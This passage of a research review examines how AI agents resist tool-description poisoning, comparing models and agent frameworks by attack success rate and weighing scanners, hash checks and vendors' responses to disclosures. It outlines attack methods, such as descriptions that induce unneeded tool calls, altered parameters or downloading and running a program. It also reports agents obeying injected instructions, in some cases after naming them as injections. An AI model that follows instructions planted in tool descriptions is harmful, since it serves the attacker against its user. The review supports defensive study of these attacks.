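4. descriptions revised on the target itself.

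A higher success rate for the second kind than for the first would suggest that the model had learned to resist the published cases. The difference between the second and the fourth would measure the effect of adaptation, and the difference between the third and the fourth would show how much access to the target helps the attacker. The tester would have to try the same number of candidates of each new kind, so that the benefit of picking the best of ten is not mistaken for the benefit of revision. The tester would then measure the final rates in fresh runs on new requests. Distinguishing a success rate of 2% from one of 6% with 80% power would require about 370 independent cases of each kind, and more if many of the cases share a server.

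*APEX* comes closest to this design. It used the same cases, agent and scoring for the original and adaptive attacks, and revised the adaptive ones using feedback from the target. But it did not test new tool descriptions written without that feedback, so it cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effect of new wording.

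## Does resistance come from the model or from the software around it?

A test of a finished agent produces one score for the model and all the software around it, including the framework, the system prompt and any approval prompts. If the investor's assistant resists 98 attacks out of 100, its developers can't tell from that score whether a cheaper model would do as well, or whether the same model would be as safe in another framework. Testing a rival product doesn't help much, because its model and software are probably both different.

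Running every model in every framework on the same attacks can separate the model's effect from the framework's. Averaging each model's results over all the frameworks shows how much the model matters, and averaging each framework's results over all the models does the same for the framework. The individual results also show whether a model does unusually badly in a particular framework, which the averages would not reveal.

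### Eighteen models in twelve frameworks

On 22–24 July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested every combination of 12 software setups, 18 models from nine providers and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720. Eleven of the setups were frameworks with more than 500,000 downloads a month, such as LangChain and CrewAI. The twelfth connected models through OpenAI's API without a framework.

In each run, the agent had access to a legitimate server, which offered five tools for handling files and making web requests, and a malicious server, which supplied the poisoned text. Every model received the same system prompt and tool definitions. An attack could count as successful if the agent made a tool call that served the attacker, even if no stolen data arrived.

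The models differed enormously:

| Model | Attack success rate | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% | GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Llama 4 Scout | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% | Qwen3-Next-80B | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% | Ministral 3 14B | 34.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1% | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% | Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
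| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% | Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% | Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 valid runs (42%), citing the poisoned description. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 tests, every model refused less than 3% of the time. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly refused in only 17 runs, and attacks on it succeeded in 77.

Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from carrying it out. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model wrote that the description was a prompt injection and then made the tool call the attacker wanted. A tester who only searched the agent's replies for signs of suspicion would have counted those four runs as resisted attacks. Nova Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, the three most vulnerable models, complied without any sign of noticing the attack.

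### Why three frameworks stood out

Nine of the twelve frameworks had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, including the direct connection, which used no framework and had a rate of 25.3%. A chi-squared test found no significant difference between the nine (χ² = 3.30 with 8 degrees of freedom, *p* = 0.91), though Shaikh and Montaruli treat the statistic as descriptive because all the frameworks shared the same models and scenarios. The standard deviation of the attack success rates is 17 percentage points across the 18 models, 7 across the twelve frameworks, and 1 across the nine similar frameworks.

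The other three frameworks differed for reasons unrelated to any check on tool descriptions.

Pydantic AI (16.6%) scored lower only because it rejects duplicate tool names, which blocked 14 of the 45 scenarios. Five of the other frameworks either failed when given duplicate names or dropped one of the two definitions. For those five, Shaikh and Montaruli merged the tool lists themselves and kept the malicious definition. Without this change, some of the five might have blocked the same attacks, so Pydantic AI's advantage depends partly on the test setup.

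Attacks on AG2 succeeded in 37 of 810 runs (4.6%), and 24 of those successes were reads of the planted file. The model still produced the outgoing calls that other attacks needed, but AG2 rarely completed them, and nothing reached the monitored server. Shaikh and Montaruli warn developers not to regard AG2 as hardened, because a different way of running the tools would send the calls. They also didn't test whether AG2 completes legitimate outgoing calls. If it doesn't, an agent built this way is safe only because it can't make the outgoing calls its job requires.

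smolagents (34.4%) presents tools to the model as pieces of Python code, and the model responds by writing code. The other frameworks describe tools in a structured format. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that safety training on structured tool definitions does not carry over to code. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by presenting the same tools to the same model in both formats within one framework.

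*Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study that *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) discusses alongside this one, found that the software around the model explained 0.5% of the variance in results. Such averages can hide large effects on individual models. Across the nine similar frameworks, the median gap between a model's highest and lowest rates was 10.2 points. Chance could explain most of that gap. When the researchers repeated the whole grid, 6.5% of the verdicts changed, which is enough to spread nine rates, each based on 45 runs, over about 8 points.

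Llama 4 Maverick's rates spanned 36.5 points across the nine frameworks, too wide a range for chance to explain. Even if a coin toss had decided every verdict, the rates would typically have spanned only about 22 points. Changing the framework therefore does affect some models, but the effects largely cancel out in the average. A company that has already chosen its model should test it in the framework it intends to use.

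### Holding the software fixed

In *COPEX*, published in October 2026, Birhan and colleagues kept the agent program the same and changed only the model. They wrote five variants of each of 25 attack types and ran each variant three times on each of nine models, for a total of 3,375 runs. Average attack success rates ranged from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3.

These averages are a poor guide to tool poisoning. Two of the 25 attack types exploit flaws in the client software or redirect network traffic, and they succeeded every time on every model, which adds 8 percentage points to each average. The category labelled "tool poisoning" covers fabricated validation results, not poisoned descriptions. Attacks through descriptions are instead listed as "dependency injection", which makes the agent call tools it doesn't need, and "parameter poisoning", which changes the values the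 user asked for.

| Model | Unneeded calls | Changed parameters | All 25 attack types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 0.0% | 44.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 45.1% |
| Qwen-2.5 (3B) | 0.0% | 20.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.2 (3B) | 0.0% | 33.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0% | 66.7% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66.7% | 33.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 80.0% | 100.0% | 74.1% |
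| Grok 4.3 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 81.6% |

Each figure in the first two columns comes from 15 runs, three for each of five variants. Most of the figures are multiples of 20%, as expected if the three runs of a variant usually ended the same way. If the repeats added no information, Opus 4.7's zero would mean no successes in five cases, and the true rate could be as high as 52%.

The data still show that models differ greatly when the software is identical. But GPT-5.5, the only model in both studies, had a rate of 12.4% in the larger grid and 67% to 80% on these two attack types. So the rates may not carry over from one test to another, though the ranking of models may.

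Birhan and colleagues also tested a different agent loop. The usual loop, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. A variant called Reflexion makes the model review its progress before each action. Over four repetitions of a test with six attack types, Reflexion lowered the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 67.5% to 59.2%, but changed the rates for the other three models by less than 2 percentage points.

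### Where the software made a large difference

Finished products can do much more to an agent's behaviour than a framework does by default. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, attacked six coding agents running on various models. Their attack used a tool's description to get the agent to call the tool, then used the tool's result to make it download and run a program. A revised version of the paper compares two releases of several agents, which shows what happens when the model stays the same and the software changes. These are the combined success rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, with up to ten attempts on each:

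| Coding agent | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 100% | 15% |
| Claude Code | 65% | 0% |
| Cline | 100% | 95% |
| Windsurf | 75% | 75% |

Xie and colleagues attribute the drops to a change in both Cursor and Claude Code. The newer releases initially give the model only the names of outside tools, so poisoned text in the full descriptions doesn't reach it right away. The releases probably differed in other ways too, and the researchers did not test the effect of this change alone.

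They call the change the decisive layer of defence and write that agents without it remain exposed whichever model runs them. Their results contradict the second claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 resisted every attempt in all four agents, including Cline and Windsurf, which had not made the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed every time in those two agents and 30% of the time in Cursor. In these tests, a resistant model gave full protection by itself, and the redesigned software greatly reduced the danger with a vulnerable one.

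System prompts may also matter. With GPT-5, the attack succeeded 90% of the time in the older release of Cursor and 20% of the time in the older releases of Cline and Trae. According to Xie and colleagues, Cline's and Trae's system prompts restricted command execution and Cursor's did not.

These results are consistent with the grid. Shaikh and Montaruli gave every agent the same system prompt and the full tool descriptions, which removed the features that distinguish these products. They found that frameworks add almost no protection by default, but developers may still be able to build protection on top of them.

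### Are more capable models easier to attack?

In 2025, several teams concluded that more capable models were more vulnerable to tool poisoning. Two later observations help explain why this could happen. *MCP-ITP* attributes the attacks' higher success rate on larger Qwen3 models mainly to those models ignoring the poisoned text less often. Liu and colleagues noted that attacks on Qwen3 32B sometimes failed because the model couldn't follow their multi-step instructions.

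It helps to split the success rate into two factors:

attack success rate = share of runs in which the model could carry out the attack × share of those runs in which it does so

Greater capability raises the first factor, while training a model to distrust such instructions lowers the second. The 2025 models almost never refused, so capability could explain much of the difference between them. The *COPEX* results are consistent with this explanation. The two smallest models, with about 3 billion parameters each, never made the unneeded calls, while every larger model made them at least 40% of the time.

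By 2026 the second factor had changed for some companies' models and not for others. Within Anthropic's Sonnet line, the rate fell from 14.5% for version 4.5 to 1.9% for version 5. Mistral Large 3, however, was about twice as vulnerable as its predecessor, Large 2, and also more vulnerable than the much smaller Ministral 3 14B.

In OpenAI's results, more capable models are sometimes easier to attack and sometimes harder. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates for attacks hidden in material the agent reads: 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol also scored highest on OpenAI's test of professional medical questions, followed by Terra and then Luna, so the more capable models were slightly easier to attack. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model, Astra, had a higher medical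 score than Sol and an attack success rate of 0.21%. One medical test is a rough measure of capability.

Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that they did not measure how often each agent completed its task with clean tools, so a low attack success rate could mean that the model resisted or that it couldn't use the tools. If a model could complete only 10% of the tasks, for example, an attack success rate of 3.6% would mean that it obeyed the attacker in about a third of the runs where it was able to.

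This may be what happened with DeepSeek-R1. Its 3.6% is one of the lowest rates in the grid, but attacks on it succeeded 66% of the time when *MCP-ITP* re-ran part of MCPTox. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 also each had the same rate in all nine similar frameworks, so attacks on either model can have succeeded at most twice in each framework. Such uniform results would be expected if the models could barely use tools in those set-ups. The low rate for Claude Opus 4.8 is easier to trust because its 223 explicit refusals are direct evidence that it recognised attacks.

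### Better training, or familiar attacks?

Shaikh and Montaruli think the best predictor of resistance is how much each provider invests in alignment, meaning training that makes a model follow its user's wishes and refuse harmful instructions. They infer this from the pattern of results and did not measure investment. They also note that differences in how models split up text and handle long contexts may contribute.

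As they acknowledge, another possible explanation is that the newer models had met similar attacks in training.

Training on descriptions of attacks is unlikely to be enough to make a model resistant. Newer models from every provider have had more chance to encounter such descriptions in training, yet Mistral Large 3 did worse than Large 2. Deliberate training against attacks is one form of investment in alignment, so those two explanations are harder to separate. OpenAI, for example, trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Whichever explanation is right, a developer needs to know whether the resistance extends to attacks the model wasn't trained against.

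Some evidence suggests that resistance comes at least partly from the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes the older Fable 5's results on a benchmark of attacks that outsiders wrote for Gray Swan's public competitions. The benchmark keeps attacks that worked on many models, and Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions. Against Fable 5, 0.6% of single attempts succeeded, close to the 0.4% in the grid. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6, especially against prompt injection. Anthropic is reporting on its own products, though Gray Swan ran the benchmark.

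Other evidence suggests that resistance depends on what the attacker wants. Xie and colleagues never got Sonnet 4.6 to run a downloaded program, despite tailoring their attack to each coding agent. But the model made unneeded calls in 60% of the *COPEX* runs, and between a third and a half of AutoMalTool's attacks on it made it enter wrong values or misread results. Stealing a password file or running an unknown program is easier to recognize as dangerous than entering a wrong limit price in a share order, which looks like ordinary work. Shaikh and Montaruli mainly tested theft, so their low rates for the newest Claude models may not hold for an attacker who only wants to alter the investor's order.

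### What the model developers report

A company choosing a model will not find a separate headline rate for attacks through tool descriptions in the September 2026 system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI, though the cards report prompt injection in detail.

Anthropic groups its tests by the agent's environment: coding, tool use, operating a screen and browsing. Gray Swan's benchmark contains 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. The rate was 4.1% for operating a screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. The most resistant model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%. "Tool use" describes the agent's task, not where the attacker put the text. Anthropic also describes detectors in its products that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, but a poisoned tool description can reach the model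 before any tool result exists.

OpenAI divides its tests into direct attacks by the user and indirect attacks through outside content. TechRepublic says indirect attacks can appear in emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses, but does not list tool descriptions. OpenAI has dropped two older tests, one of connectors to outside services and one of search and function calling, because recent models resist nearly all of their attacks. On a version of Gray Swan's benchmark with 1,810 attacks, the rate of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

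These scores also combine the model with other software. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on. When Anthropic's filters flagged a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in 23% of all runs and about half of the coding runs. It seems to have made no difference to the success rate, since attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 runs with the older model and 4 of 5,471 runs with Fable 5.1. But a customer who runs a model with different filters can't assume the published rate will apply.

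### What a framework could check

Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of all the frameworks and located where each one passes tool descriptions to the model. No framework looked for suspicious instructions, limited the length of descriptions or compared new descriptions with old ones. Some had features that resemble defences but address other problems. Agno can ask the user to confirm a tool call, but does not check the description that led to it. smolagents can run code in an isolated environment, which limits the damage but does not stop the model from reading poisoned text. Pydantic AI checks that a tool's parameters have the right types, but accepts any text as a description.

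The researchers propose three additions:

- storing a hash of each tool's description and schema when the server first connects;
- comparing the hashes at later connections, and warning the user or rejecting the tool if they differ;
- scanning descriptions for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length.

Comparing hashes would detect a rug pull, but not a description that was poisoned from the start. To catch those, they built a simple scanner and tested it on their 45 scenarios and on 125 benign descriptions from ten public servers. It rejected 20 scenarios (44%) and flagged nine benign descriptions (7.2%). All 20 rejections came from the check for instruction-like wording. The attacks it missed were worded differently or put their text outside the description.

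Six of the nine false alarms came from harmless descriptions that included an instruction to use another tool from the same server. Good documentation often includes such instructions, so these false alarms would be hard to avoid. At the scanner's false alarm rate, a user with 50 harmless tools would see three or four warnings. If one description in a thousand were poisoned and the scanner caught 44% of those, only about one warning in 160 would identify a poisoned description. Shaikh and Montaruli call scanning a partial control. They don't report how much it would have lowered the attack success rate, which depends on whether the 20 rejected scenarios were the ones that usually worked.

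A language model scanner did not clearly help with poisoned descriptions either. Birhan and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 read every tool schema and every result before the agent saw it. Across eight attack types and four models, this lowered the average attack success rate from 80.6% to 53.8%. But the attack that used descriptions to cause unneeded calls succeeded 75% of the time with or without the scanner. The success rate for changed parameters fell from 55% to 50%, or one run in 20.

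Software can also check the call an agent is about to make. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, studied tools that behave normally for several calls and turn harmful only when the agent makes a particular final call. Nothing in such a tool's description need look suspicious. Their system, VISTA-Guard, looks at how the tool has behaved so far and at the parameters of the proposed call, then accepts or rejects it. The best version let through 4.2% of harmful calls and blocked 5.0% of harmless ones. They combine the two error rates into one score:

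score = 100 − 2 × (% of harmful calls accepted) − 1.5 × (% of harmless calls rejected)

with a minimum of zero. The best version scored 84.2 on cases like those it was trained on, but only 56.9 on less familiar ones. Its protection may therefore be much weaker against tools unlike those in its training data.

Shaikh and Montaruli add that other frameworks could deliberately copy Pydantic AI's rejection of duplicate names. They also want the protocol to label text as description or instruction. The labels would help only if something other than the server assigned them, since a malicious server could mislabel its own text.

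### Who should do the checking?

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, all of which declined to treat the behaviour as a flaw in their software:

| Recipient | Subject | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Unchecked tool information | The library should pass on exactly what the server supplies |
| LangChain | Skipped checks on tool inputs | The software works as intended |
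| Microsoft (AutoGen) | Changed tool schemas | Its documentation says that MCP servers are trusted |
| MCP software kit | Rug pulls | The host should review tool calls |
| deepset (Haystack) | Tool poisoning | Users should vet servers as they would any outside service |

The vendors' position is reasonable because a general-purpose library can't determine which instructions a developer wants its agent to follow. Guessing could produce false alarms like the scanner's. The host application also has more information about the user and can request approval.

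Shaikh and Montaruli reply that the vendors assume a trust boundary that does not exist when a malicious server arrives as an ordinary package. Each organisation passes responsibility to another, so the model becomes the only effective defence. No model provider contractually guarantees resistance to injection, and an update could change that resistance without notice.

Their reply is strongest for rug pulls. The software that fetches the tool list is well placed to detect a changed description, which requires no judgement about what the text means. Reviewing each call is a weaker substitute because a person has to notice when something is wrong, and some agents run with nobody watching. The case for making frameworks judge the content of descriptions is weaker, given how many attacks the scanner missed.

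The rejections don't show how the whole industry would respond. The five reports covered only two of the frameworks in the grid, LangChain and Haystack, since Microsoft's AutoGen is a separate project from AG2. deepset did agree to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.
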